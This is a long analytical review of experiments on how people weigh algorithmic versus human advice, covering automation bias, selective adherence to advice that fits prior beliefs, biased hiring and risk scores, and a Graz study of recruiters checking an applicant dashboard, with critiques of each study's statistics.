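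weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of an earlier group and only a pound below the truth. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. At those weights, someone whose first guess was 140 pounds would give a final answer of about 150 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and about 147 if they thought it came from other people.

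People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when 215 participants forecast the positions of songs in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 predicted how much one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. The researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than other people's, by 14 percentage points.

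Several differences between these experiments and the Dutch ones could explain the conflict. For example, the Dutch table listed both the algorithm and the consultants as 95% accurate. In the American weight, song and attraction experiments, people had to guess how good each source was, and many probably assumed that an algorithm would be better. In another of the experiments, on air travel from US states, participants could base their bonus pay on either a statistical model's estimate or a human one. They were much more confident in the model (3.76 on average) than in the human estimates (2.69). When the human estimate came from another participant, 88% chose the model.

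If that is the reason, the two sets of results do not conflict. People prefer algorithms because they expect them to be more accurate, and the preference disappears when they are told that human advice is equally accurate. The American version may be more realistic for an office, because suppliers often advertise the accuracy of their software, while hardly anyone publishes an accuracy figure for consultants.

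Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found that people had remarkably high trust in algorithmic risk assessments compared with those of human experts. This trust persisted even when respondents had read that algorithms do no better than lay people or are ill suited to the forecasting task. Expected accuracy therefore cannot fully explain the trust, unless respondents did not believe what they read.

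The experiments also differed in the human adviser they used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared the algorithm with consultants, whose job is to give advice. Most of the American experiments compared an algorithm with another participant or the average of many participants, and preferring a calculation to a random stranger is not evidence of undue trust in algorithms. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this reading, because physicians relied on advice equally whether they believed it came from AI or from an experienced radiologist.

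But better human advisers do not always remove the gap. In their final main experiment, Logg and colleagues used forecasts from a tournament in which thousands of people compete to predict political events, and described them either as the forecasters' average or as an algorithm's estimate. Across these questions and the photograph task, ordinary participants still gave the algorithm more weight. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, the source of the advice also had an effect when the human adviser was an expert.

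A third difference is whether participants could see evidence against the advice. The American participants had a photograph, or a graph of a song's past positions, and their own first guess, and nothing in front of them contradicted the advice. One piece of advice in the tournament experiment turned out badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened (a Western country imposing sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage), but participants could not have known this at the time. For the Dutch participants, the next column gave a reason to doubt the score. Kennedy and colleagues' respondents fall between the two, because they had read something unfavourable about algorithms in general, but knowing that a tool is mediocre does not necessarily give a person reason to doubt a particular prediction.

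Perhaps, then, people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's until evidence about the case contradicts it. Running the school-board task with and without the written evaluations, with the advice labelled as algorithmic or human in each version, would test this. If the algorithm had more influence only when the evaluations were missing, that would resolve the conflict. The trust game would remain an exception, since its players also had contrary evidence.

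The kind of answer people gave probably matters as well. Weight on advice captures even a shift of two or three pounds in an estimate of body weight. When participants chose which of three teachers to dismiss, a slightly greater inclination to believe an algorithm would register only if it changed their choice. Most sided clearly with the written evaluation and would have needed a large push to choose differently. A real preference for algorithms could therefore show up in estimates of body weight but not in the choice between teachers.

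The American participants relied too little on the algorithm, not too much. In a follow-up experiment with 671 people, the algorithm combined 314 earlier estimates, while the human adviser was one randomly chosen person from the same pool. The statistically best policy was to average one's own guess with the person's (a weight of 0.5) and to adopt the algorithm's figure outright (a weight of 1). Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favored the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it. Because the advice in most of these experiments was good, giving the algorithm more weight (algorithm appreciation) generally made people more accurate.

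Preferences also depend on how the question is worded. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people were about equally divided when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not change their preference. Because opinion is so evenly split, small changes in the wording, the task or the choice of participants could determine whether an experiment finds a preference for algorithms or for people. Studies of risk scores in criminal justice, including Kentucky's, have not found clear default deference either.

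### Professionals and experience

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts for their jobs more often than the 301 ordinary participants did. The professionals discounted nearly all advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the same advice from an algorithm. Dutch civil servants were also harder to influence than Dutch citizens, so it is plausible that people with a professional stake in a subject rely more on their own judgement. We can't be sure that expertise was the cause in either case. The American professionals also differed from the ordinary participants in other ways, as 67 of the 70 were men and they were older on average.

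The American professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, while the Dutch were markedly warier of the algorithm than of human advice. Expertise could explain a general reluctance to take advice, but something else must explain the extra distrust of the algorithm, and the scandal is the obvious candidate.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that their results do not rule out automation bias. Their participants made a decision about an imaginary school, using a scoring system that was new to them. Civil servants who work with a system every day may come to trust it, and the researchers think automation bias could become more common as that happens. The space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues is consistent with this, because the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so after a long run of correct ones.

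Experience with an algorithm does not always build trust. Logg and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found algorithm aversion only after participants had seen the algorithm make errors. Before that, participants either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Whether deference grows with use should therefore depend on whether users see the errors.

In decisions like the school board's, people rarely find out whether the advice was good. Once a teacher has gone, nobody learns how well that teacher would have done, and the same holds for an applicant who never gets an interview. A board could use a poor scoring system for ten years without seeing clear proof that it was poor, and its members could grow comfortable with it. In study 3, the civil servants who knew about government algorithms seem to have been more sceptical, but they had just seen an algorithm's failures exposed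 in public.

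## Experiments on advice that fits what people already believe

The school-board experiments gave little support to selective adherence, since participants dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher slightly more often in one study and less often in the next. But an ethnic stereotype is only one kind of prior belief. People may find advice more persuasive when it confirms beliefs they formed through training and experience.

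### Police officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* tested this on Dutch police officers. The researchers invited about 400 officers and analysed the answers of 124, who judged 294 cases in total. Each case described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose one of two locations to go to and cut off the suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

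The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would expect suspects to pass. Robbers in a fast car, for example, usually head for the highway. The experiment varied whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by highway. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

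| Average trust in the advice (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Agreement with officers' own judgement raised their trust in the advice by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Advice that went against their judgement still scored nearly 5, well above the midpoint of the scale, so the researchers go too far when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

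The researchers also conclude that officers follow matching advice, but they do not report how often officers followed each kind. They show only that officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. At the average trust levels for mismatched and matching advice, their fitted curve gives follow rates of about 57% and 59%. Agreement may also have influenced the choice of location directly, rather than through trust. The choices of a fifth group, who received no recommendation, could have indicated how many officers would have gone to the expected place anyway. The researchers left this group out of the published analysis because their hypotheses concerned trust in a recommendation.

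Explanations made no detectable difference, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so a benefit as large as the effect of agreement is still possible. Citizens seem to respond more readily to explanations, perhaps because they rarely have a professional judgement of their own that competes with the explanation. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any form increased trust. More trust is not always an improvement, however. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that an explanation should ideally help people decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or check it against something else.

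If officers favour advice that matches their own view, they will catch some of a system's errors but miss those they would make themselves. A system corrected for bias would also struggle to persuade officers who hold that bias. Whether the experiment supports these worries depends on why the officers trusted matching advice more.

### Three readings of the same result

When people follow advice that fits what they already believe, the simplest explanation is that they are acting on the belief and the advice has no effect. An officer who expects robbers to take the highway would go there with or without a recommendation. If the belief is a prejudice, acting on it is ordinary discrimination, which the school-board experiments could not rule out.

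Another possible explanation is that people are weighing evidence sensibly. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the robbers will take the highway and a 30% chance that they will take a back road. The system is right 65% of the time, whichever of the two routes it recommends.

1. The officer's odds for the highway are 70 to 30, or 2.33.
2. If the system recommends the highway, the odds rise by a factor of 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86, to 4.33. The chance is now 81%.
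3. If it recommends the back road, the odds fall by the same factor, to 1.26. The chance of the highway is still 56%.

The officer goes to the highway either way, and so always follows matching advice and never follows mismatched advice, even though the officer gives both recommendations exactly the same weight. The officer should also trust the matching recommendation more, since it has an 81% chance of being right and the other has 44%. One statement in the police trust scale was that the AI "gave a correct recommendation", so an officer with no bias would have scored matching advice higher.

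The third reading is true selective adherence, which means giving the same advice more weight because it is welcome. An officer who, without grounds, treats the system as 80% reliable when it agrees with them and 55% reliable when it disagrees is adhering selectively. Motivated reasoning would produce this form of adherence. The results of the police experiment are consistent with all three readings.

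On the second reading, agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the person and the system reached their views from different information. If the system recommends the highway because robbers often use highways, and the officer expects the highway for the same reason, treating their agreement as added support counts the same fact twice.

### Risk scores for black and white defendants

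Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, came closer to distinguishing between the interpretations because some of their participants received no advice. They asked 554 members of the public in the United States to predict whether defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles that included the defendant's race, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. Some also saw the prediction of an algorithm that Green and Chen had trained on real defendants' records. The algorithm used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race.

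Green and Chen calculated the algorithm's influence much like weight on advice, but with group averages in place of one person's first and final estimates. They could do this because both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500. If the average prediction of a defendant's risk is 30% without advice and 42% with it, and the algorithm's prediction is 50%, the influence is (42 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.6. Subtracting the predictions made without advice removes any prejudice people would have shown anyway.

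When the algorithm's prediction was lower than participants' own, it had almost the same influence for black and white defendants (about 0.6 for both). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants were more willing to raise their risk estimates on the algorithm's advice when the defendant was black, as selective adherence predicts.

The effect is small and somewhat fragile. The algorithm's higher predictions raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.076). It becomes clearly significant only when Green and Chen treat every prediction as independent, even though many concern the same defendant. The racial difference in influence also appeared only where the algorithm's prediction was about ten points above people's own,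 so a difference of 0.14 in influence amounts to 1.4 points of estimated risk.

Green and Chen also found that participants who saw the algorithm's prediction chose a higher risk than it did in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. This comparison does not subtract the results of the group without advice, so it could include prejudice unrelated to the advice. After Green and Chen adjusted for criminal history and other characteristics, race was no longer significantly associated with departures from the algorithm's prediction. Participants raised the risk for defendants with many arrests and convictions, although the algorithm had already counted them, and black defendants had more of both on average. The double counting that makes agreement misleading can therefore disadvantage a group even when nobody is thinking about race.

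The advice still made people more accurate, by about the same proportion for both races, but the algorithm alone did better than people who had its help.

Risk scores may also lead people to focus more on reducing risk at the expense of other values, as Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. A talk on related experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reported that participants became more risk-averse when they saw such scores. More risk-averse people would give high scores more weight than low ones, whoever the defendant was. If an experiment pairs minority names only with high scores, researchers could mistake this effect of risk aversion for selective adherence.

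### A hiring algorithm that marks down Turkish applicants

In these experiments, the algorithm either did not use race or was not designed to disadvantage anyone. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) tested what people do when the advice itself is discriminatory. A mock hiring algorithm scored eight applicants for each of two jobs, and 260 German speakers, few of whom had worked in recruitment, could change the scores with a slider. Each applicant had an equally qualified counterpart. Half of the participants saw fair scores, and the other half saw Turkish applicants score ten points lower than equally qualified Germans.

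In the biased group, 54 of 130 people (42%) said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans. The share who noticed the bias may be lower, because 15 of the 130 people who saw fair scores said the same. If a similar number in the biased group would have said so anyway, only about a third of that group noticed.

The biased group nevertheless changed the scores more, by an average of 11.8 points per applicant compared with 9.5 in the fair group. Most of the changes reduced the bias. Averaged over both jobs, the biased group closed about six points of the ten-point gap between Turkish applicants and their German counterparts, leaving the Turkish applicants about four points behind. The fair group moved scores in the same direction by less than two points, so the bias itself prompted about four points of the correction.

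People can evidently correct individual scores without noticing the pattern. Among those who saw biased scores, the ones who changed more were no more likely to report a bias. A recruiter might raise two applicants' scores because their CVs look strong, without realising that both applicants were Turkish. These changes help the two applicants but give the company no reason to fix the software.

Selective adherence predicts that people with a lower opinion of Turks would leave the biased scores unchanged. The evidence for this is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitude with the amount of correction in each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant (−0.156, p = 0.012), and it would not remain significant after a standard adjustment for running six tests. The amount of correction also counts changes in both directions, so someone who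 lowered a Turkish applicant's score even further would appear to be resisting the algorithm.

Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report a bias. The correlation was weak (0.18), and the analysis seems to have included the half of the sample who saw fair scores and had no bias to notice. The resulting model classified 73.5% of people correctly, the same as guessing that nobody noticed a bias. Participants answered the attitude questions after the hiring task, so seeing an algorithm discriminate against Turkish applicants may have led some to report warmer feelings towards them.

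### Advice that goes against the stereotype

To find selective adherence, researchers also need to give people advice that contradicts the stereotype. Wilson, Sim and colleagues did this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people recruited online in the United States, who were not professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Choosing three suitable candidates therefore meant favouring one group.

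Each participant first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were moderately biased, at rates Wilson and colleagues took from tests of three real language models. Others were extreme and included only white candidates or only non-white candidates. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates when given the extreme recommendations.

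| Type of job | No advice | AI recommends only white candidates | AI recommends only non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | 49% | 90% (fits the stereotype) | 9% (goes against it) |
| Low-status | 41% | 85% (goes against it) | 14% (fits the stereotype) |

Participants followed the advice about equally often whether it fitted the stereotype or not, about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status jobs. Neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, participants who said the recommendations were unimportant showed the reverse of selective adherence. They hardly changed their choices when extreme advice fitted the stereotype, but changed them by 49 percentage points on average when it did not.

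The experiment also makes the first reading unlikely, at least on average, because people without advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. These participants may have shown less bias than they would at work, although Wilson and colleagues hid the study's purpose from them.

People will not necessarily follow biased advice nine times in ten. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the advice to break the tie and lose nothing by following it. That alone may explain the high deference. In the German experiment, the equally qualified counterpart appeared on the same screen with a higher score, and people corrected part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues' results do not rule out selective adherence when one candidate is plainly better and the advice gives people an excuse to ignore that.

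### A design that could tell the readings apart

Researchers can test the first reading by including a group that gets no advice, as they could for the school board. Sensible weighting is harder to tell apart from selective adherence, because both predict that people will follow advice more often when it matches their beliefs. The two differ in how far they predict the advice will move people from where they started.

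Researchers would therefore need to record how likely each participant thinks an outcome is, give advice that randomly supports or contradicts that view, and ask again. They should compare the change in odds rather than in percentage points, because the officer in the earlier example gave the advice the same weight both times but moved up by 11 points and down by 14.

Participants would also need to know how reliable the advice is, and that it is equally reliable whichever answer it gives. Otherwise, someone who is fairly sure of the answer may reasonably take disagreement as a sign that the system is poor, and give its advice less weight. To study stereotypes, researchers would swap the names on otherwise identical files.

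None of the four experiments does all of this.

| Experiment | Group or round without advice | Advice both for and against the belief | Each person's own view of the case before the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *‘Just like I thought’* | Yes, but left out of the analysis | Yes | No |
| Green and Chen (2019) | Yes | Yes | No, only the average of another group |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | No | No, scores were either fair or biased against Turkish applicants | No, only general attitudes |
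| Wilson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only general beliefs |

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP means "data-generating process") does measure people's beliefs before and after they receive AI recommendations. Participants in the experiment tended to give the advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion, as people often do with human advice. The same method would work for the school-board decision or the escape routes.

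To test whether people are more selective with algorithms than with human advisers, an experiment would need another group that gets the same advice from a human. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests choosing human advisers whose recommendations happen to match the AI's, so that researchers don't have to lie to participants about the source.

Asking people for a first opinion may itself make them defer less. Green and Chen avoided this problem by using the average of a separate group as the starting point. But an average hides differences between people, so selective adherence could be strong among the few who firmly hold a stereotype but barely detectable in the group as a whole.

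## The Graz laboratory experiment on checking an applicant dashboard

The experiments on stereotypes and prior beliefs varied the advice and recorded who followed it. In Graz, Kupfer and colleagues gave everyone the same flawed scores but varied the instructions that came with the dashboard and the way its first screen presented the scores. An employer could change both cheaply.

Every participant in the experiment had the algorithm's scores when choosing applicants, and none received the same scores from a human. The results can therefore show whether a warning or a different screen changes how much people check, but not whether algorithms cause deference.

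### The dashboard and the planted mistakes

The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 93. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and their average age was 23. The researchers excluded three people because of technical problems and four because they were much faster than average in both tasks. Excluding very fast participants is a common way to remove people who are not trying. But in a study of automation bias, the fastest people are also the most likely to have accepted the scores without checking, so excluding them may hide some of the behaviour under study.

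Participants imagined that they were recruiters. They picked five of ten applicants for head of a marketing department, then did the same for branch manager of a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each job. The dashboard had three levels:

- The overview page listed all ten applicants with their scores and a few keywords from each CV.
- A main page for each applicant described their education, work experience and personality. It led to detail pages with charts comparing the applicant with the job requirements.
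- A transcript showed each applicant's answers to a chatbot's questions about their personality.

In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one suitable applicant, the Magister holder. Participants could discover these mistakes only on the second level. Five of the ten applicants were suitable, and participants scored one point for each of those they chose. Picking five at random would earn 2.5 points on average. Picking the five with the highest scores would presumably earn three or four, given the dashboard's mistakes.

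The dashboard's designers had made checking easy. A report on the project for AMS, Austria's public employment service, bases the design partly on data protection law. The law requires that recruiters can intervene in the preselection, that their intervention counts, and that they have enough information to use their own judgement. People may check less in software that shows them less information.

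All participants read a short description of the three levels. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that artificial intelligence had processed the applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read that the law protects applicants from decisions based solely on automated processing, that participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they were responsible for the selection. This group also expected to answer questions about its reasoning afterwards, but never had to.

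Half of each group saw one percentage per applicant on the overview page. The other half saw three ratings on a five-point scale, for education, abilities and personality.

Participants did take in the texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the warned group's agreement that they had checked the dashboard because errors might occur averaged 4.0, compared with 3.0 in each of the other groups. The responsibility group agreed more than the others that they had checked because data protection law made them feel responsible (3.5, compared with 2.7 and 2.6).

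### What the warning changed

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, task 1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, task 2 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on main applicant pages, task 1 | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Seconds on main applicant pages, task 2 | 285 | 244 | 269 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, task 1 | 27 | 36 | 24 |
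| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, task 2 | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, task 1 (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, task 2 (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning got people to open more pages. People who checked more tended to choose better, but the warned group did not choose significantly better than the others.

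The evidence that the warning increased checking is weaker than it first appears. For each of the two tasks, Kupfer and colleagues report nine measures of checking below the overview page, giving 18 comparisons between the warned group and the group with basic instructions. Four were significant. One was the number of detail pages in task 1, and the other three were the time, clicks and pages on the chatbot transcripts in task 2, which record much the same behaviour. The four p-values were between 0.03 and 0.04, so none would remain significant after a standard adjustment for 18 comparisons.

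Still, the warned group was ahead on 16 of the 18 measures. The gap in detail pages opened was also almost as large in task 2 as in task 1, although Kupfer and colleagues do not mark it as significant in task 2. The warning probably led people to open more pages, because a gap that recurs at about the same size is better evidence than a single p-value just under the threshold.

The two exceptions were the times spent on the main applicant pages, which were shorter for the warned group in both tasks. In task 1, the warned group spent only about half as long there as the group with basic instructions. The times on all pages below the overview add up to 231 seconds for the warned group and 310 for the basic group. If these figures are right, warned participants clicked more but spent less time reading.

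However, the figure of 121 seconds may be a misprint. The gap it implies is about 2.6 standard errors, which should have been significant, but Kupfer and colleagues report no significant difference in time for that task. A value of 221 would fit both the test result and the pattern in task 2. Even with that value, warned participants would not have spent longer than the others on the pages that described each applicant's education and experience.

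The general instruction to check everything gave no guidance on which pages were most useful, and some of the extra checking also went to the wrong pages. In task 2, the warned group spent twice as long on the chatbot transcripts, which did not contain the planted mistakes. Use of the transcripts correlated only weakly with good choices (0.12 to 0.23, mostly not significant).

It is also unclear which part of the warning had an effect. Only this text described the system as artificial intelligence and explained how it calculated the scores. It also mentioned past errors and told people to check. Perhaps reading about the errors made participants sceptical, as Kupfer and colleagues assume. But participants may have become warier because they learned that the scores came from AI, or they may have just followed the instruction to check. Testing these explanations separately would require more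 groups, each reading only one part of the text.

### Feeling better about the same choices

Warned participants rated their own decisions 0.54 points higher than the group with basic instructions did. Kupfer and colleagues think the higher ratings reflect the extra effort, which is plausible, but the questionnaire makes the result hard to interpret. Only two of its four statements were about having invited the most suitable applicants. The other two were "I considered all the information before making a decision" and "I accepted the dashboard assessments without checking them", and agreeing with the last one lowered the rating.

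The warned group had just read that it was essential to check all relevant information. Its higher rating may therefore be partly due to people remembering the instruction and saying they had obeyed it. If the warning did make people more confident, that could be a drawback, because a company might end up with recruiters who are surer of their choices without choosing better.

### Why a benefit would have been hard to see

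The task left little room for improvement, because people with basic instructions already chose an average of 4.10 suitable applicants out of five in task 1 and 4.46 in task 2.

Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the task was rather simple, but the sample was also too small. They planned for an effect of d = 0.4, a difference between two averages of 0.4 standard deviations, which is about 0.3 of an applicant in this experiment. To produce that difference, the warning would have had to prevent a third of the mistakes in task 1 and more than half of those in task 2.

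They calculated that 90 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. That is not correct for a comparison between two of the instruction groups, each of which had about 30 people:

1. With 30 people in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26 standard deviations.
2. A true effect of 0.4 is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.26 = 1.55 standard errors from zero.
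3. The result counts as significant only if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so chance has to add at least 0.41 to the true effect.
4. Chance does this about 34% of the time.

The experiment thus had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. An 80% chance would have required about 100 people per group, or 300 in total for the three instructions. The error may have come from confusing two measures of effect size. For a comparison of six groups, the standard calculation gives about 90 people in total if the 0.4 is a value of Cohen's f. On that scale 0.4 is a large effect, equivalent to d = 0.8 when there are two groups.

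The data cannot establish that the groups chose equally many suitable applicants, although Kupfer and colleagues write that they did. In task 1, warned participants chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the group with basic instructions (d = 0.36). This effect was almost as large as the one the researchers had planned for, but it was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 fewer suitable applicants to 0.7 more. In task 2, the warned group did slightly worse, with an interval from about 0.45 fewer to 0.3 more.

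The scoring adds to the uncertainty because a participant loses a point for any unsuitable choice, whether or not the dashboard's mistake caused it. Counting the people who rejected the Magister holder, or who invited an applicant without an essential qualification, would measure commission errors more directly, but Kupfer and colleagues do not report either number.

### The responsibility text

The group that read about its legal responsibility did not differ significantly from the group with basic instructions on any measure of checking or decision quality. However, the experiment could have missed even a near doubling of checking, since the confidence interval for detail pages in task 1 runs from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more.

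The experiment also doesn't show that the warning works better than the responsibility text. In task 1, the warned group opened 4.7 more detail pages than the responsibility group, a gap of only about 1.8 standard errors. One text had a few significant effects and the other had none, but the difference between them may be due to chance.

Kupfer and colleagues had expected an effect because accountability reduced errors in the earlier flight simulations. One of their two explanations for the result draws on earlier research suggesting that people perform better when they have to answer for how they decide, but not when they answer only for the outcome. This explanation does not fit the experiment well, because participants read that they had to verify the assessment and would answer questions about their reasoning, and both concern how they decide.

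Their other explanation is more convincing. People in experiments usually expect the researchers to judge them, so participants with basic instructions may already have felt responsible. The questionnaire could not detect this because it asked whether people felt responsible "due to the GDPR", the EU's data protection law, which only one group had read about. If everyone felt watched, we can learn little from the experiment about offices where nobody is watching.

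### One score or three ratings

Showing three ratings instead of a single percentage changed only how long people spent on the overview page, although Kupfer and colleagues had expected it to make them check more and choose better. Participants with three ratings spent 181 seconds on that page in task 1 and 106 in task 2, compared with 106 and 63 seconds for those with the single percentage. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they looked at the other pages. They also chose about equally well, with 4.28 suitable applicants for three ratings and 4.17 for the single percentage in task 1, and 4.43 and 4.26 in task 2.

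Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the single percentage gave people too little information, so they moved on sooner to pages with more. They also accept a simpler explanation, that one number takes less time to read than three. The simpler explanation fits better, because people with the single percentage did not spend the time they saved on the applicants' pages.

The abstract nevertheless advises companies to provide less aggregated data "to reduce automation bias and enhance decision quality". The experiment tested both parts of that claim and supported neither. If the single percentage had led people to check the evidence sooner, that would be a reason to use it. People who saw the three ratings made slightly better choices in both tasks, but differences that small often arise by chance. With about 46 people per display, the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting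 an effect of d = 0.4, so it doesn't show that the display is irrelevant either.

Both displays also showed people the system's verdict before they saw any applicant's file. The difference between one summary and three may have been too small to matter. A stronger test would compare either display with an overview page that shows no scores until the recruiter has opened the files.

The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked differently with the two displays. In a footnote to *Check the box!*, they report one significant interaction (p = 0.049) but advise against interpreting it. That caution is sensible because each combination of text and display had only about 15 people.

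### A second paper on the same participants

In *The application of AI in digital HRM* (human resource management), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) studied how people moved through the dashboard while choosing applicants. They describe this as a separate study and cite *Check the box!* as earlier research, but the two papers almost certainly use the same data.

Both papers report 93 participants with an average age of 23 and a standard deviation of 3.89 years. In both, 68% were women, 90% were full-time students, and ten had some background in human resources. The two jobs, the ten applicants, the three mistakes, the time limit and the three instructions also match, and the papers have five authors in common. In *Check the box!*, warned participants made about 1.5 more clicks on the chatbot transcripts than the basic group in each task, and Malin and colleagues also estimate this difference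 at 1.5.

The two papers should therefore count as one experiment with two analyses. Malin and colleagues are surprised that their results differ from those of *Check the box!*, but the difference comes from the analysis, not from new participants.

The papers also differ on what participants read. According to Malin and colleagues, everyone knew that an AI had processed the applications, but the instructions printed in *Check the box!* mention this only to the warned group. If everyone knew, the mention of AI cannot explain the effect of the warning.

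The experiment may also be older than its publication dates suggest. Universität Graz's *KI in der Personalauswahl* ("AI in personnel selection") reports that the project team presented its results in April 2021, including a prototype display tested in an experiment. If this was the same experiment, participants made their choices before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. Students today might react differently to a warning that an AI has processed the applications.

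### Those who never opened a file

In the second paper, each participant chose applicants for two jobs, for 186 selections in total. In 31 of these, or one in six, the participant did no checking and never went beyond the overview page. Thirteen people did this for both jobs and five for the first job only. All 31 selections contained at least one mistake.

This is the clearest sign of weak automation bias in the experiment, but part of it may have other causes. Some students probably wanted to finish quickly and would have skimmed a colleague's ranking just as fast. A comparison group given scores from a human would have shown how many students this was true of.

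Together, the two papers suggest that nearly everyone who looked at any applicant looked at nearly all ten. In task 1, the 93 participants opened an average of 7.7 main applicant pages. Since 18 of them opened none, the other 75 must have opened about 9.5 on average. The same calculation for task 2 gives 9.7. This conclusion assumes that the reported averages count each applicant's page once, which fits the spread of the data.

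That would also help to explain why the warning did not clearly improve choices. The people with most to gain from it were the few who never left the overview page, and it seems to have led few of them to open the applicant files. In task 1, warned participants opened 8.1 main applicant pages on average, against 7.4 for those given basic instructions. Two or three more people opening the files would account for that difference, so most of the additional clicks must have come from people who were already checking.

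### Attention to the top of the ranking

Malin and colleagues also claim that the ranking caused status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. In task 1, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant's pages more often than any other applicant's, and in task 2, 20 did. If attention had been spread evenly, each applicant would have been the most viewed for about nine participants. The three lowest-ranked applicants got less attention than those in the middle.

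People did not spread their attention evenly, but status quo bias is only one possible reason. Anyone learning to use a new dashboard is likely to start with the first name on the list, which would also explain why the figure fell from 36 to 20 in the second task. The paper does not explain how it counted people who viewed several applicants equally often. If it credited ties to the first name on the list, the top applicant's lead is partly an artefact of the counting.

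Paying more attention to likely hires can also be sensible. A recruiter who reads the top five files most closely has a good chance of finding the two overrated applicants but a poor chance of finding the underrated one. The measure also covers where people looked, not whom they chose, so it doesn't show that they relied too much on the ranking.

Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants in random order or without a ranking. The advice is reasonable, but they did not test it, because every participant saw a ranked list. A study could list the applicants in random order for half of the participants, with the same scores beside their names, to separate the effect of the score from that of position in the list.

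### Even checking and better choices

For the selections in which participants opened files, Malin and colleagues measured how evenly they spread their views across the ten applicants. Those who spread their views more evenly chose better, partly because they also viewed more applicant pages in total. Views of the chatbot transcripts again made no detectable difference.

The researchers interpret these links as causal, but participants decided how to search, and a conscientious student would probably look at every applicant, open more pages and think harder about the choice. If so, telling recruiters to divide their attention evenly might do little for those not inclined to think hard.

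The same analysis contains some evidence that the warning improved choices, although the paper hardly discusses it. Other things being equal, warned participants scored 0.054 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of an applicant when choosing five. The difference was only just statistically significant. The paper's main finding is instead that the warning did not change the relationship between how evenly participants checked and how well they chose.

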